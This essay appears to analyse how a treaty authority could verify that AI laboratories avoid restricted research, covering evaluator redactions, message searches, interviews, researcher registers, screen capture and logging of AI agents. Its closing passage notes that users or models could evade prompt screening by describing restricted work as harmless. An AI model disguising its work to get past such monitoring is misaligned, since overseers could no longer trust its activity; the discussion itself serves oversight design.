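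Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, defended the redactions in a statement printed in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that revealing what was driving the speed-up would give others a roadmap for going faster. The same argument would apply to restricted research, because an authority that published its full proof of a violation could spread the method it was trying to suppress.

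McCandlish also said that this study was separate from the company's commitment to embedded evaluators. Anthropic made the cuts under its wider right to remove any non-public information, so they do not indicate how it will use the narrower categories announced in October.

Some of METR's other practices would suit an inspection. For its study of AI research at Anthropic, METR received substitute codenames for unreleased models, which let it discuss them without using the company's internal names, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. In an earlier review, METR (2026) read the unredacted version of an Anthropic report on sabotage risks and assessed the company's redactions against four criteria, including their scope. For its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR also worked from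 a private version of the report and described every redaction that was important to its conclusions. A verification authority could likewise have someone outside the inspection team read what the host had removed and state whether the finding still held without it.

### The dispute over publication

The October terms followed a dispute over who would control the evaluators' reports. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had said in September that external evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". OpenAI agreed days later that assessors should have editorial independence. In October, Reuters reported, citing two people familiar with the discussions, that both companies had nevertheless sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. Those people said that on 5 October the companies still wanted strict editorial control. By 8 October,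 according to one person, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

The companies feared that evaluators would take proprietary information to rivals. Measures under discussion included having laboratory employees watch the evaluators work and barring evaluators embedded at one laboratory from working at another at the same time. A person who knew of past dealings with the laboratories told Reuters that, to judge a model's risk, an evaluator may need information that the company considers crucial intellectual property.

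Anthropic replied that the report described some of its discussions inaccurately. It said evaluators it had worked with before controlled their methods, criteria, conclusions and what they published, but it reserved the right to comment on and approve reports by new firms. OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports. It said its standard practice was to redact confidential information, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major redactions. METR and Redwood's summary later in October showed that this was not true of OpenAI's own exercise in July and August.

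The account of the negotiations relies on unnamed sources, but the evidence that companies have wanted control over what evaluators publish is firmer. Reuters saw a contract that barred an evaluator from publishing confidential information without the company's consent. Anthropic's terms, announced on 15 October, still require some evaluators to get its approval before publishing. NDTV describes three tiers. Evaluators in the first, including the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need permission to publish. Those in the second see more and can publish without approval. METR, in the third, has employee-like access and publication rights similar to those in the second.

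Formal publication rights may matter less than the evaluator's need to be invited back. In its *Frontier Risk Report*, METR acknowledged that it depends on good relationships with companies. It also acknowledged that it had set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions and had sometimes left out an unflattering claim that was neither solidly defensible nor very relevant. Reuters reported that METR and Redwood stood by their findings on the Hugging Face incident, but had also weighed the risk of deterring developers from inviting outsiders to investigate serious incidents. These admissions are good evidence of the pressure on evaluators, who had little to gain by making them.

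Money can create a similar dependence. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that Anthropic will pay its first embedded evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture, with which it already runs a joint business group. A group of evaluators argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the laboratories they assess. Inspectors paid by a verification authority would avoid that conflict, and a laboratory could not threaten to end their access.

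### Readers whom nobody invited

The companies evaluated in 2026 had agreed to admit the evaluators, which made the work easier, but treaty inspectors could not count on the same cooperation. Anthropic encouraged its staff to share information with METR as they would with a colleague who studied AI risks. Researchers would probably say much less and write fewer notes if they thought an inspector might accuse them of breaking a treaty. The companies could also choose whom to admit and what to leave out. Their cooperation is therefore weak evidence that the same controls would work at a laboratory with something to hide.

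None of the evaluators was working for a rival state. The companies worried mainly about an evaluator going to work for a competitor, and an information barrier inside METR or a ban on simultaneous work reduces that risk. Neither would do much to stop a Chinese inspector in San Francisco, or an American one in Beijing, from passing the method to a government that wanted it. The inspector might be legally required to report it on returning home, where the host could not enforce a ban on later work. Evaluators' security would also matter more, since a state could try to steal their notes. METR (2026) reported two security incidents that year, though it believed that neither exposed sensitive information.

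The PCAOB protocol let officials of one state inspect a rival's files, but those files described company accounts. No arrangement described here has yet let a rival state's inspectors read frontier AI code. For passages that contain an algorithmic secret, the authority could use readers from countries without a leading laboratory, whom both the host and its rivals had accepted in advance. Two of them would read each passage separately and answer the question in the request, so that no finding depended on one person's memory or honesty. The United States or China might still dispute the answer and send a few analysts to read the sealed exhibit. Those analysts would learn the secret, so the agreement should require a written reason for the dispute before anyone opens the exhibit.

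## Employee communications, interviews and work histories

Inspectors can learn from code what a laboratory built, but rarely who asked for the work or what they intended it to do. To find that out, inspectors need written communications from the time, interviews with staff, and sometimes work histories. These sources pose a greater risk to employees than code does, because a careless search of messages can reveal someone's illness, and a carelessly handled list of staff can put lives in danger.

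### Searching messages in six steps

In the invented case of the 12 unexplained jobs, inspectors ended up reading 600 project messages. A search like that could run as follows.

1. **Preserve.** The laboratory stops deleting messages that might matter. Inspectors read nothing yet.
2. **Limit.** The request names the nine people, the project and the 14 days.
3. **Agree search terms.** The laboratory tries each proposed term and tells inspectors only how many messages it finds. If "faster" finds 2,000 and "data ordering" finds 40, both sides can see which one needs narrowing.
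4. **Filter.** A separate team, which takes no part in the inspection, removes legal advice and private matters.
5. **Release.** Inspectors read the rest under view-only access.
6. **Record.** The team lists each item it withheld, with the date, the sender, the recipients and the reason, but not the content.

Search terms miss messages that refer to work by a nickname, and a team with something to hide will use nicknames. Inspectors can estimate how much a search missed by reading a random sample of the remaining messages. If each of the nine people sent and received 50 messages on each of the 10 working days, there would be 4,500 messages, of which 3,900 would remain unread after the search. The separate team could read 300 of those at random. If none was relevant, inspectors could be 95 per cent confident that no more than about 1 per cent of the 3,900, or 39 messages, were relevant, though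 even one of those could be important.

Each side's trust in the review of employee communications depends on who conducts it. The laboratory's own lawyers could hide evidence, and verification authority staff who are not inspectors could pass on gossip or secrets. Lawyers from a third country, accepted in advance by both sides, would be safer. They should also check claims of legal privilege, since a manager can copy a lawyer into any conversation to make it look like legal advice.

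### Meta's challenge to the European Commission

A court has examined this kind of search in detail in a competition case, *T-451/20*. In 2019 the European Commission suspected that Facebook, now Meta, was abusing its market power through its use of data and its classified-advertising service, Marketplace. The Commission first asked for categories of documents and let the company's lawyers select them. According to Alessi (2026), Meta submitted only a handful, when the Commission had expected many more.

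The Commission then demanded every document that any of 58 named employees had written or received since January 2013 and that contained certain search terms. After months of negotiation, it replaced this demand in May 2020 with a narrower one covering three executives. Meta faced a possible penalty of €8 million for each day it failed to comply (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Competition*, 2023).

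Even the narrower demand covered 729,417 documents in the data investigation alone, an average of about 243,000 for each executive, according to the EU General Court's *Order of the President of the General Court* (2020). An official who spent one minute on each document would need almost seven working years. The search terms included "big question", "for free", "shut down" and "not good for us", which appear in many kinds of conversation. Jalabert-Doury and Wilks (2023), in *EU General Court Rules on Protection of Private Data in Competition Investigations*, write that Meta had to run 2,500 search terms on its internal systems. The Commission's side later told the EU's highest court that the list was far shorter than Meta claimed, PYMNTS reported.

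Meta handed over 645,459 of the documents in August 2020 and asked the General Court, the EU's second-highest court, to protect the other 83,958. These included wills, autopsy reports, workplace complaints, employees' political opinions, security assessments of the company's buildings, and letters to partners, children and doctors. The Commission admitted that some of what it had requested was irrelevant, but argued that if a company's lawyers decided what was relevant, they could leave out damaging documents without anyone knowing.

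The court's president accepted that argument. He also found that an official who reads someone's medical record cannot unread it, so a later victory for Meta would come too late for the person concerned. In October 2020 he therefore suspended the demand for documents that were unconnected with Meta's business and contained sensitive personal data, until the two sides had set up a virtual data room. The procedure had four parts:

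- Meta picked out the sensitive documents and sent them separately.
- As few investigators as possible could read them, with an equal number of Meta's lawyers present in person or online.
- The lawyers could comment before the investigators put a document in the case file.
- A disputed document stayed out of the file while the lawyers explained their objection. If they still disagreed, they could ask a director in the Commission's competition department to decide.

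The Commission adopted these rules that December. It also let Meta remove names and identifying details, unless investigators gave a reason for needing them.

In May 2023 the General Court dismissed Meta's case. It held that a request is necessary if the Commission could reasonably suppose, when making it, that the information might help show whether a breach had occurred. It refused to judge the search as a whole and examined only the terms that Meta had specifically challenged. According to Foo, Meta had likened the Commission to a fishing super trawler. Meta appealed, arguing among other things that the request lacked safeguards equivalent to those that apply when officials inspect a company's premises, according to the grounds published by EUR-Lex.

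In February 2026 the court's adviser on the case, Advocate General Athanasios Rantos, recommended rejecting both of Meta's appeals. His opinion does not bind the judges, who were then beginning their deliberations (Court of Justice of the European Union, *Advocate General Rantos proposes the dismissal of the appeals by Meta Platforms*, 2026).

### What an AI agreement should change

The data room in the Meta case is a good model for the filtering step, but it covered only documents with no link to the company's business. The General Court let the Commission read in the ordinary way, outside the room, any documents that mixed business and personal information, and Rantos agreed. The engineer's message about dialysis, data ordering and the navy would be a mixed document, so inspectors following the Meta rules would read all of it. A separate team should remove individual sentences rather than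 sort whole documents.

Reviewing search terms one at a time also favours inspectors who submit long lists. A company facing 2,500 terms cannot realistically contest each one, and the court presumed that the unchallenged terms were valid. An AI agreement could cap each request at, say, 30 terms and require inspectors to explain any term that returns more than a set number of messages. Rantos warned against judging necessity purely by quantity. This is a reasonable concern, because a common word may be the only name a team gave its project. Exceeding the threshold should therefore require an explanation but not block the term.

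The courts also accepted the Commission's access partly because its officials owe a duty of professional secrecy. The president observed that the documents would go to the Commission's staff, not to a competitor. The draft AI agreement would pass everything to the United States and China, where the competitors are, so a court that applied the same reasoning to the draft might well reach the opposite result. In the data room, a Commission official made the final decision on disputed messages. For the same reason, the agreement should not give that decision to an official of the inspecting body.

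### Who sits in on an interview

Even after reading employees' messages, inspectors may have questions that only the people who wrote them can answer. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, representatives of the inspected state must be present when inspectors interview a facility's staff, and they may object to a question as irrelevant. If the lead inspector insists, the question goes in writing to the state, which answers it. This procedure works for technical questions, such as what a valve does, but is useless for finding out whether a manager told staff to hide a project.

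Another problem with Scher's suggestion that the researcher's own country oversee the interview is that this country may not be the host state. If the researcher were a Chinese citizen at a San Francisco laboratory, a Chinese official would oversee an interview about an American company's research. The company would object, and the researcher might too.

In November 2002, the UN Security Council gave weapons inspectors in Iraq the right to interview Iraqis without government observers, inside or outside the country, and to help witnesses and their families leave. In March 2003, the chief inspector, Hans Blix, reported that inspectors had asked 38 people for private interviews and that 10 had accepted on the inspectors' terms. He added that it was hard to rule out undue influence on interviews inside Iraq. Since Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes years earlier, most of those who refused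 probably did so out of fear rather than to hide a breach. An AI researcher's refusal to speak alone with inspectors is therefore weak evidence of a breach.

No state official should be in the room for any researcher's interview. If each researcher could choose, one who asked the official to leave would appear to be planning to inform. The researcher could bring a lawyer, and a neutral observer could stop improper questions. The authority would keep a sealed recording outside the host state, which a judge could open if someone complained of misconduct. This arrangement protects the host state's secrets less well than an official who can interrupt, so the interviewer should have to work from written questions that the observer has already checked against the purpose limit.

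Inspectors should also hide which witnesses they most want to hear from. If they need to talk to 3 people, they could interview those 3 and 12 others chosen at random, each for the same length of time. A government looking for an informant would then have 15 suspects instead of 3. If each interview lasts an hour, the extra interviews would take up 12 hours of other people's time.

### Silence, lawyers and lie detectors

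Interviewees may risk prosecution if they answer inspectors honestly, since Scher expects that penalties for restricted research could include prison. Protection against self-incrimination varies by jurisdiction. In the United States, the Fifth Amendment lets people refuse to give answers that could incriminate them, but the Supreme Court held in *United States v. Balsys* (1998) that it does not cover fear of prosecution by a foreign government. In *Saunders v. United Kingdom* (1996), the European Court of Human Rights found a businessman's trial unfair because prosecutors had used answers that government inspectors had compelled him to give. China's criminal procedure law requires suspects to answer investigators truthfully, although they may decline irrelevant questions.

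A treaty therefore needs its own rule, which could let any researcher stay silent and forbid the employer and the state to punish that silence. The authority could still record the question about the laboratory as unresolved, because the right to silence belongs to the researcher, not the company. Where an answer matters more than a prosecution, the authority could offer immunity, so that no party to the agreement may use the answer, or anything it leads to, against the witness. This has to bind every party because a researcher immune in one country could otherwise face charges in another. Immunity is more suitable for a junior engineer who ran the jobs than for the director who ordered them.

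A right to a lawyer is of little use to a researcher if the lawyer works for the laboratory, which may have an interest in blaming the researcher. Researchers should be able to choose their own lawyer, at the authority's expense, from a list of lawyers cleared to hear technical secrets. The list should include foreign lawyers, because a local lawyer may be no freer to speak than the client if the government can withdraw the lawyer's licence.

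Scher also proposes research into lie detection. He notes that the CIA and the National Security Agency require their staff to take polygraph tests, although scientists have not established that the tests are reliable for screening. He argues that even weak signals could prompt further investigation. To use invented figures, if 5 of 1,000 researchers had broken the rules and a test flagged 80 per cent of violators and 15 per cent of innocent people, it would flag 4 violators and about 149 innocent people. Only about 1 in 38 of those flagged would be guilty. A failed test should not justify opening someone's mailbox.

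### Experts who vanish from view

Inspectors need to know whom to interview. The version of the draft agreement on the If Anyone Builds It website would help by providing for monitoring of the "employment status and whereabouts" of people who once worked on restricted topics or now work in adjacent areas. The idea has a wartime precedent. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed in a library that papers on nuclear fission had disappeared from American and British journals, and he warned Stalin that those countries must be working on a bomb.

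AI research may be suited to the same kind of inference, because few people can lead it. The website cites David Luan, then head of Amazon's laboratory for artificial general intelligence, who said in 2025 that he would trust fewer than 150 people with a very large computing budget to build a frontier model. If 20 of them left their jobs in the same few months and no employer, university or conference could account for them, a secret project would be one plausible explanation.

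The authority would need little information to run the alarm, and no names or addresses until it went off. In an invented example, a register covers 5,000 researchers in 25 skill groups of 200. In a normal quarter, 2 per cent of each group, or 4 people, drop out of view because they retire, fall ill or start companies. If departures are independent, a given group would lose 12 or more people by chance about once in 1,100 quarters. An alarm set at 12 would therefore give a false alarm roughly every 11 years across all 25 groups.

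In practice departures are not independent, since dozens of people leave together when a laboratory closes. The authority would therefore first look for a public explanation for a cluster. A more serious weakness is that a competent government would keep the researchers in their declared jobs on paper, or have them work on the secret project in the evenings. And if AI systems do most of the research, as Scher expects, a secret project may need few experts. The register would mainly catch violators who had not arranged a cover story, which limits how much intrusion it can justify.

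### The ruling on athletes' whereabouts

A European court has upheld French anti-doping rules that require athletes in a testing group to report their movements. Every three months, the athletes must say where they will be each day and name a 60-minute slot in which testers can find them without warning. Professional players' unions, individual athletes and the cyclist Jeannie Longo had complained that the rules violated their right to private and family life.

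In *FNASS and Others v. France* (2018), the European Court of Human Rights agreed that requiring athletes to report their whereabouts for unannounced doping tests intruded on their private life and could intrude on their home. But it found no violation, because the rules protected athletes' health and fair competition. The judges thought that weakening the rules would make doping more dangerous and go against an international consensus that unannounced tests are needed.

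The court's reasoning about whereabouts monitoring of athletes does not extend easily to AI researchers, although a government could cite the case, since preventing a catastrophe is at least as weighty an aim as clean sport. Testers need to know where an athlete will be at a given hour because the evidence is in the athlete's body and soon disappears, so a test a week later may find nothing. Evidence of restricted research is on computers and in other people's memories, and knowing where a researcher was at a given hour adds nothing to it.

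Athletes can also end the duty by giving up competition, but the draft would cover people because of their past work, so they could not end their duty by quitting. The ruling therefore supports a duty to report a change of employer far better than a duty to report daily movements. The ruling would not bind the United States or China, which are outside the court's jurisdiction.

### Names on a list

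A register of people able to build a dangerous technology can also be used to target them. In June 2025, shortly before Israel attacked Iran's nuclear sites, Iranian state media claimed that documents taken from Israel showed the IAEA had given Israel the names of nuclear scientists who were later killed. The attack killed more nuclear scientists, and Israel's army named nine.

No one disputes the deaths, but they don't show that the agency leaked information. A leak would violate the agency's standard agreement, which bars it from passing information to other states. The accusation came from a government in open conflict with the agency, and documents selected by one side's intelligence service are weak evidence until outsiders have examined them.

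At least some of the names were available without any leak. In March 2007 the UN Security Council published a list of Iranians whose assets states had to freeze. It gave the names and positions of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, whom assassins killed in 2020, and Fereydoon Abbasi-Davani, who survived a bombing in 2010 and died in the 2025 attack. It also disclosed that Iran had refused an IAEA request to interview Fakhrizadeh, so readers could infer how important inspectors thought he was. Disclosing an interview request can therefore identify someone as important, although the list doesn't show how the killers chose or found their victims. An AI agreement should keep interview requests as confidential as the answers.

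### A register that holds less

The register in the 25-group example could work with the following entries.

| Field | What it would hold | What it would leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Identity | A code number | Name, date of birth, photograph |
| Skill | One of 25 broad groups | Project titles, unpublished methods |
| Employer | Declared laboratory, university, other company, government or none | Salary, manager, reasons for leaving |
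| Location | Country, or a region with several million people | Home address, journeys, daily movements |
| Date | The quarter | The day or hour |

Code numbers don't conceal people's identities when a group is too small. If the register showed one specialist in training methods in a thinly populated region, anyone in the field could guess who it was. The authority should therefore merge any entry that describes fewer than, say, 20 people into a larger group or region. For the 150 or so people at the top of the field, the register would then show little more than a count for each country.

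When an alarm goes off, someone has to be able to match a code number to a name. The draft agreement already requires each country to have a domestic agency that keeps in touch with researchers near the restricted areas, so that agency will know the names anyway. The danger is that foreign governments could obtain them through the authority. The authority could store each name encrypted and divide its key among the domestic agency, the authority itself, and a judge whom the host state accepts.

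A key can be divided by treating it as a number, drawing a straight line that crosses the vertical axis at that number, and giving each holder a different point on the line. Any two points determine the line and so reveal the key, while a single point is consistent with every possible key. The authority and the judge could therefore identify the 12 missing researchers together if the host state refused to help. A spy who broke into the authority would get only one point for each name and could not read any of the names. Each name has its own key, so decrypting 12 would leave the other 4,988 encrypted.

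The host state could still leave people off the register. Inspectors could check it against the names on papers published before the agreement, which would reveal academics who had been left off but not engineers who had never published.

Entries also need expiry dates. The authority could delete each quarter's record of employers and locations after two years, and remove people from the register five years after they last did relevant work, unless a judge approved an extension for a stated reason. Those periods are guesses, and the second is hard to set because it depends on how quickly expertise goes out of date. Five-year-old expertise would be worth little in a fast-moving field, but it would stay useful for much longer if the agreement succeeded in stopping restricted research.

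## Screen and keystroke capture

Screen and keystroke capture, the most intrusive step on the evidence ladder, could reveal work that researchers didn't mention in messages or interviews. Monitoring products usually collect a mix of five kinds of data.

| Data | What it could show about restricted research | What it catches by accident |
|---|---|---|
| Screen images | Code, results and chats about an undeclared project | A medical letter, customers' records, messages from friends |
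| Keystrokes | Commands that start a computing job | Passwords, and sentences deleted before sending |
| Application and website use | Hours in a tool that no declared project needs | Visits to a union's or a clinic's website |
| Clipboard | Code copied from one project to another | Bank details and access keys |
| File transfers | Files sent to an undeclared server or a USB drive | Payslips and family photographs |

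For the laboratory, the most dangerous accident is capturing passwords. A keystroke log stores passwords that the screen shows only as dots. An authority that kept the keystrokes of 1,000 researchers would hold working passwords to much of the laboratory, and anyone who stole them might be able to reach the model weights. Logging software can skip password boxes, but engineers also type access keys into command windows, where the software may not recognise them.

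The capture of drafts may be the worst intrusion for the employee. The engineer who mentioned dialysis might have typed that sentence, decided not to send it and deleted it. A keystroke log would still contain the sentence, although a search of messages would never find it. Screen images also expose people who don't work at the laboratory, such as a customer whose records an engineer is correcting.

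### Inspectors in the employer's place

Scher proposes installing monitoring software on researchers' work devices. He does not specify which data inspectors should collect through it, but he suggests that automated analysis could protect privacy.

Companies already use data-loss prevention, which blocks or reports sensitive files leaving the network, and endpoint detection, which checks computers for signs of intruders. Some also log what staff do in particular applications, and classified government sites use similar tools. In each case, the organisation that owns the secrets also controls the records. Scher's proposal would give outsiders, possibly from a rival state, access to records that organisations normally keep to protect their secrets from outsiders.

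Restricted research would also be harder for the software to detect than a suspicious file transfer. A large file going to an unknown server stands out in almost any company, but restricted research can look just like lawful research on a screen.

In April 2026 the AI developer Meta introduced this kind of recording for a purpose other than inspection. Its Model Capability Initiative records American employees' mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes in work applications and takes occasional screenshots. According to The Decoder's *Meta tracks US employees' clicks and keystrokes to train AI agents*, the aim was to teach AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) to use office software. Meta promised to protect sensitive content and not to use the data in performance reviews.

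Outlook Business' *Meta Halts Employee Tracking Initiative MCI Amid Privacy Breach*, relaying Reuters, describes a flaw that opened the databases of recordings to all Meta employees. Meta discovered the flaw on 18 June and issued a fix within four hours, but the fix failed. On 22 June an engineer warned that the data were still exposed, and Meta suspended the programme. Reuters had reported in May that the tool was collecting more data than Meta had disclosed and storing it unencrypted. Meta said it had no indication that employees had improperly looked at the data.

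Commercial monitoring products have leaked data by design. Fortune's *Your boss's monitoring app didn't just watch you* (2026) describes tests by researchers at three American universities, who signed up as an employer, installed nine widely used products and logged in as a worker. All nine sent names, email addresses or other identifying details to outside companies, including Facebook and Google. The products also sent data about workers' devices and browsing to 145 outside domains, including one owned by Yandex, the Russian search company. A verification authority would therefore need software that could send data to only one address and whose code both the authority and the host state had examined.

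### 2.88 million images a day

Taking one screenshot every 10 seconds over an eight-hour day produces 2,880 images per person, or 2.88 million a day for 1,000 researchers. If a reviewer spent two seconds on each, a day's images would take 1,600 hours to review, so the authority would need 200 full-time reviewers, one for every five researchers. In practice, software would have to check the images first and flag any that looked like restricted research.

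As with lie-detector tests, most alarms would be false because violations are rare. Suppose, using invented rates, that 1 person-day in 10,000 involves restricted research, and that the software flags 90 per cent of those days and 1 per cent of the rest. A laboratory with 1,000 researchers would then have about 10 false alarms a day and one true alarm about every 11 days, so about 1 alarm in 112 would be true. If false alarms fell at random, 92 per cent of innocent researchers would set off at least one in a year of 250 working days.

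Detecting more violations would barely increase the share of alarms that are correct. Even if the software caught every violation, only 1 in 101 alarms would be correct. Cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1 per cent would raise the share to about 1 in 12.

Inspectors could also wait for a pattern, such as alarms on at least four days out of five, but this rule would still flag people doing controlled research. Their lawful projects resemble restricted research, so they would set off the alarm day after day. An estimate that the rule would catch 92 per cent of researchers who broke the agreement all week and clear almost everyone else wrongly assumes that each day's result is independent.

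Checking each alarm against a different source, such as the computing-job log, is more promising. If that check had the same error rates as capture, and its errors were independent, nearly half of the alarms confirmed by both would be true. Inspectors following the evidence ladder would start with the log anyway and use capture only where doubt remained.

### European law on watching staff

European courts and regulators have considered this kind of monitoring several times. The leading case concerned Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian employee who had set up a Yahoo Messenger account to help his company's clients. According to the American Society of International Law, the company told him in 2007 that it had monitored the account and found conversations with his brother and fiancée. The company, which had banned private use of its equipment, dismissed him.

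In the European Court of Human Rights' *Monitoring of an employee's electronic communications amounted to a breach* (2017), the court announced that it had found a violation of his right to private life and correspondence, by eleven votes to six. It did not forbid monitoring. It faulted the Romanian courts, which had not properly assessed whether the company had warned him, according to EDRi's *Human Rights Court sets limits on right to monitor employees*. The judgment lists what national courts should consider:

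- whether the employer clearly told staff in advance that it might monitor them
- how much it monitored, for how long, and how many people saw the results
- whether it had a legitimate reason, which must be stronger for reading content than for recording that a message was sent
- whether a less intrusive method would have worked
- what happened to the employee, and whether the employer used the results for its stated aim
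- what safeguards existed, especially against reading content without prior notice.

An AI agreement could meet the first condition by requiring that every researcher be told about the software. The fourth would be harder to meet, because inspectors can often answer the same question from job logs and selected code.

Germany's Federal Labour Court had gone further two months earlier, in case 2 AZR 681/16. An IT company told its staff by email that it would log all internet traffic and asked anyone who disagreed to object, but nobody did. It then installed software that recorded every keystroke and took regular screenshots on a web developer's computer. The developer admitted spending about three hours over several months writing a computer game, and up to 10 minutes a day on email for his father's firm. The company said the recordings showed much more, and dismissed him.

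*Evidence from long-term keylogger surveillance cannot be used in a dismissal lawsuit* (Schreiner, 2018) explains why the company lost. Failing to object did not count as consent, and the email had played down what the software would record. The court considered the intrusion as severe as constant video surveillance. An employer could justify it only with hard evidence that the particular employee had seriously breached his duties, and this employer had none. The court therefore refused to consider the recordings. It suggested that even consent might not have made them lawful, but it would have allowed the company to keep a browser history without the content of the pages.

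In December 2024, the French data-protection regulator, the CNIL, fined a property company €40,000 over its monitoring of staff. The company's software took regular screenshots and counted any period of 3 to 15 minutes without a keystroke or mouse movement as inactivity, for which the company could dock pay. In its *Rapport annuel 2024* (2025), the CNIL explains that staff may be working in a meeting or on the telephone while the computer is idle, and that screenshots can capture private material. Arthur Cox (2025), a law firm, adds that the company had not assessed the privacy risks beforehand or properly informed its staff. Several people also shared one administrator login, so nobody could trace who had viewed the recordings.

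The CNIL has not relaxed its position since. In 2025 it sanctioned 16 organisations over video surveillance of employees, and in *Sanctions and corrective measures* (2026) it repeated that permanent filming is lawful only in exceptional circumstances, such as a specific security problem. Carolan (2026) writes in *Meta's Worker Surveillance Tests EU Rules on AI and Labor* that Meta left its European staff out of its recording programme because EU privacy law does not permit such surveillance. A European Commission spokesperson told her publication that the AI Act also bans software that infers employees' emotions. That ban might cover software that looks for signs of guilt in how someone types.

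These cases involved employers protecting their own interests, whereas an agreement meant to prevent a catastrophe would have a more important aim. The CNIL's point about idle computers would not apply, since inspectors would have no reason to measure productivity. But its objection to screenshots would apply to inspectors too, as would the German court's requirement of evidence against a particular person. A law that imposed continuous capture on thousands of lawful researchers would be vulnerable to legal challenge in Europe. It would have a much better chance if it allowed capture only of one researcher's device for a fixed period, on a judge's order and with evidence of a serious breach.

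American employers have more freedom to monitor staff. Fox News' *Meta tracks workers to train AI agents* notes that they can generally do so as long as they give notice. But a government that required the same recording would have to comply with the Fourth Amendment.

### What monitoring does to the people monitored

Two meta-analyses suggest that electronic monitoring raises stress slightly without improving work. Ravid, White, Tomczak and colleagues (2023), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Electronic Performance Monitoring on Work Outcomes*, combined 94 samples covering more than 23,000 people. They found that monitoring increased stress, with no evidence that it improved performance. Workers viewed monitoring more favourably when it was more open and less invasive.

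Siegel, König and Lazar (2022) found a correlation of 0.11 between monitoring and stress, and of about zero between monitoring and performance. Monitoring therefore accounts for only about 1 per cent of the variation in stress between people. The average may understate the effect of continuous capture, which is more intrusive than many of the systems employers use. Neither analysis tested monitoring by a foreign inspector who could help send someone to prison.

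An average is also a poor guide to individuals. Lannie Duong, an American pharmacist, told the Associated Press that her employer counted the minutes she spent on calls and appointments and asked in evaluations why she took so long. She said she felt "almost completely hopeless" and went on medical leave. This is one account, but it suggests much of the harm comes from how managers use the data. An AI agreement should therefore forbid the laboratory from using captured material in decisions about pay, promotion or dismissal, even if the laboratory's own computers store it.

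Meta's staff objected although the company had promised not to use the data to judge them. More than 1,500 signed a petition, according to Entrepreneur's *Meta Moves Forward With Its Controversial Plan to Track Employees*. They complained about privacy, security, battery life and having no control over when the software was recording. Meta then let staff pause the recording for up to 30 minutes at a time and request a full exemption.

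Inspectors could not copy those concessions, because a violator would exploit them. They could instead ask the laboratory to give each researcher a second, unmonitored computer for private matters, with no access to the laboratory's code or chips. Staff could write to a doctor or a union without being recorded, and less private material would reach the inspectors. However, someone could still type an algorithmic secret into the second computer from memory.

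### What the software cannot see

Screen and keystroke capture covers only the devices where it is installed. It misses work on a personal laptop, a conversation on a walk, a sketch on a whiteboard, and anything a researcher works out in their head. Someone can also photograph a monitored screen with a phone without leaving a trace on the computer.

Scher suggests closing some of these gaps by having researchers work in secured rooms without personal devices, as people who handle the most secret American intelligence do. Inspectors could also check network activity and door records, which some companies already use to find employees secretly holding a second job. Secured rooms would make it harder to carry a method out in a file or photograph, but a researcher could still remember it and test it on a few chips elsewhere.

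Capture is also aimed at only one of the three groups that worry Scher: established laboratories that generally obey the law. The other two are secret government projects and independent researchers who might break the law out of conviction. A government hiding a project would not install the software, and inspectors may not know that the independent researchers exist. At an established laboratory, the software might catch a small team hiding work from its own management, but managers who had ordered the violation could have the team use unmonitored machines.

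### Recording less

Inspectors could keep some of the benefits of capture while recording much less. The figures in this comparison are based on 1,000 researchers, one image every 10 seconds, and invented sampling rates and time limits.

| Design | Images recorded per day | Main strength | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Continuous capture | 2.88 million | Keeps a full record of work on the device | Treats every researcher as a suspect |
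| Random capture, one day in 20 | 144,000 | May deter long projects | Usually misses brief ones |
| Capture of three named suspects | 8,640 | Leaves everyone else alone | Starts only after suspicion arises |
| Event logs without content | None | Show transfers and unusual tools | Cannot show which method someone tested |
| Processing on the device, with deletion after 24 hours | 2.88 million, of which few leave the device | Leaves little to steal | Depends on software that the laboratory could tamper with |

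Random capture works better against a team than against one person. With the same 90 per cent detection rate, it would have a 60 per cent chance of flagging a researcher who did restricted work for 20 days. If five researchers each did so, it would have a 99 per cent chance of flagging at least one. Staff would have to know that recording might happen but not when, and the software would have to give no sign that it had started. The German ruling makes this design risky in Europe, because most people recorded would be under no suspicion.

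Deleting images after a day would limit the damage from a theft like the one Meta's flaw made possible. A thief would find at most one day's images, rather than the 720 million that would accumulate in a year. If the software raised an alarm, it could save an encrypted copy of the few minutes of images that triggered the alarm, so the researcher could challenge the finding. But deletion would not reduce false alarms, and the laboratory's engineers would still have physical control of the devices.

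Event logs are the best permanent measure. They record that someone opened a program, copied from a code library or sent a 4-gigabyte file to an outside server, but not the content itself. Such a log could have exposed Linwei Ding's copying of Google's files without capturing his screen. Event logs also resemble the browser history that the German court would have allowed. Content capture could then be limited to named suspects.

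### Logging AI agents instead of people

If AI agents do a growing share of the research, inspectors could learn more from the agents' records than from researchers' screens. Agents work mostly in text, so a log of an agent's instructions, the commands it ran, the code it changed and the results it received would describe an experiment more completely than screenshots, and software could search it directly. Logging an agent would also intrude less on researchers' privacy than capturing their screens, which can show medical appointments or union meetings.

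A log of a research agent's activity would contain some private information about the people who use it. An engineer might tell an agent to restart a job because she is at the hospital, or ask it to summarise a mailbox. The laboratory could reduce this exposure by giving research agents no access to mail or personal calendars, and by removing researchers' names from the instructions before inspectors see them.

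The greater harm would be to the company. A researcher may try an idea without writing down why it failed, but an agent's log could record every attempt, including the failures. One stolen log might therefore be worth more than a year of a researcher's screen images. Inspectors should leave the logs in a sealed archive at the laboratory and open only the parts that concern an unexplained job.

Agents would also produce more alarms. If each of the 1,000 researchers ran 10 agents, and the software wrongly flagged 1 per cent of each day's agent logs, inspectors would face about 100 false alarms a day instead of 10. Checking them would intrude less on staff, but each check would show an inspector more of the laboratory's methods.

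Scher proposes a related check on the chips that run AI models. Software would scan users' prompts, and the models' tool use and replies, for signs of restricted research. AI companies already screen for other forbidden uses, so he expects this one to be fairly easy to add. Proving to outsiders that the screening covers every relevant chip would be much harder. Users or models could also disguise the work, for instance by describing a training experiment as something harmless.

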